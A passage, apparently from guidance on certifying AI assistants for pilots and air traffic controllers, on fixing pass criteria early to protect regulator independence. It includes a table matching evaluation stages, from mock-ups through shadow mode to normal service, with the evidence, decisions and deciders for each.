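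Agreeing on criteria early can protect the regulator's independence. If the developer and the regulator have recorded that controllers must catch at least 57 of 59 wrong orders, neither can easily decide afterwards that 54 is close enough. The regulator's independence is at greater risk when it helps choose the solution, because it then has a reason to want the test to succeed.

### Which evidence supports which decision?

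The table lists the stages in the order an AI assistant for pilots or controllers might reach them. The exact permissions depend on the country and the system.

| Stage | Main evidence | Decision it can support | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walkthrough or mock-up | Whether users have the information they need, and which questions remain open | Whether to continue with the concept, and which certification objectives apply | Developer, with advice from the regulator |
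| Wizard of Oz trial or part-task simulation | How users respond to correct and incorrect advice in part of the job | The division of work between person and machine, and the plan for later tests | Developer, who agrees the plan with the regulator |
| Full simulation | Performance of trained users in busy periods, in emergencies and when the AI fails | Whether the design is ready for a restricted live trial | Developer and operator, with the regulator's permission where the law requires it |
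| Shadow mode | Accuracy and false alarms on live data | Whether the AI is accurate enough to show to users | Developer and operator |
| Limited live use | Performance of ordinary staff with the finished system, under restrictions | Approval for a stated use, together with the earlier evidence | Certifier |
| Normal service | Incidents, changes in users' behaviour and the effects of updates | Whether to continue, restrict, extend or suspend use | Operator, under the regulator's oversight |
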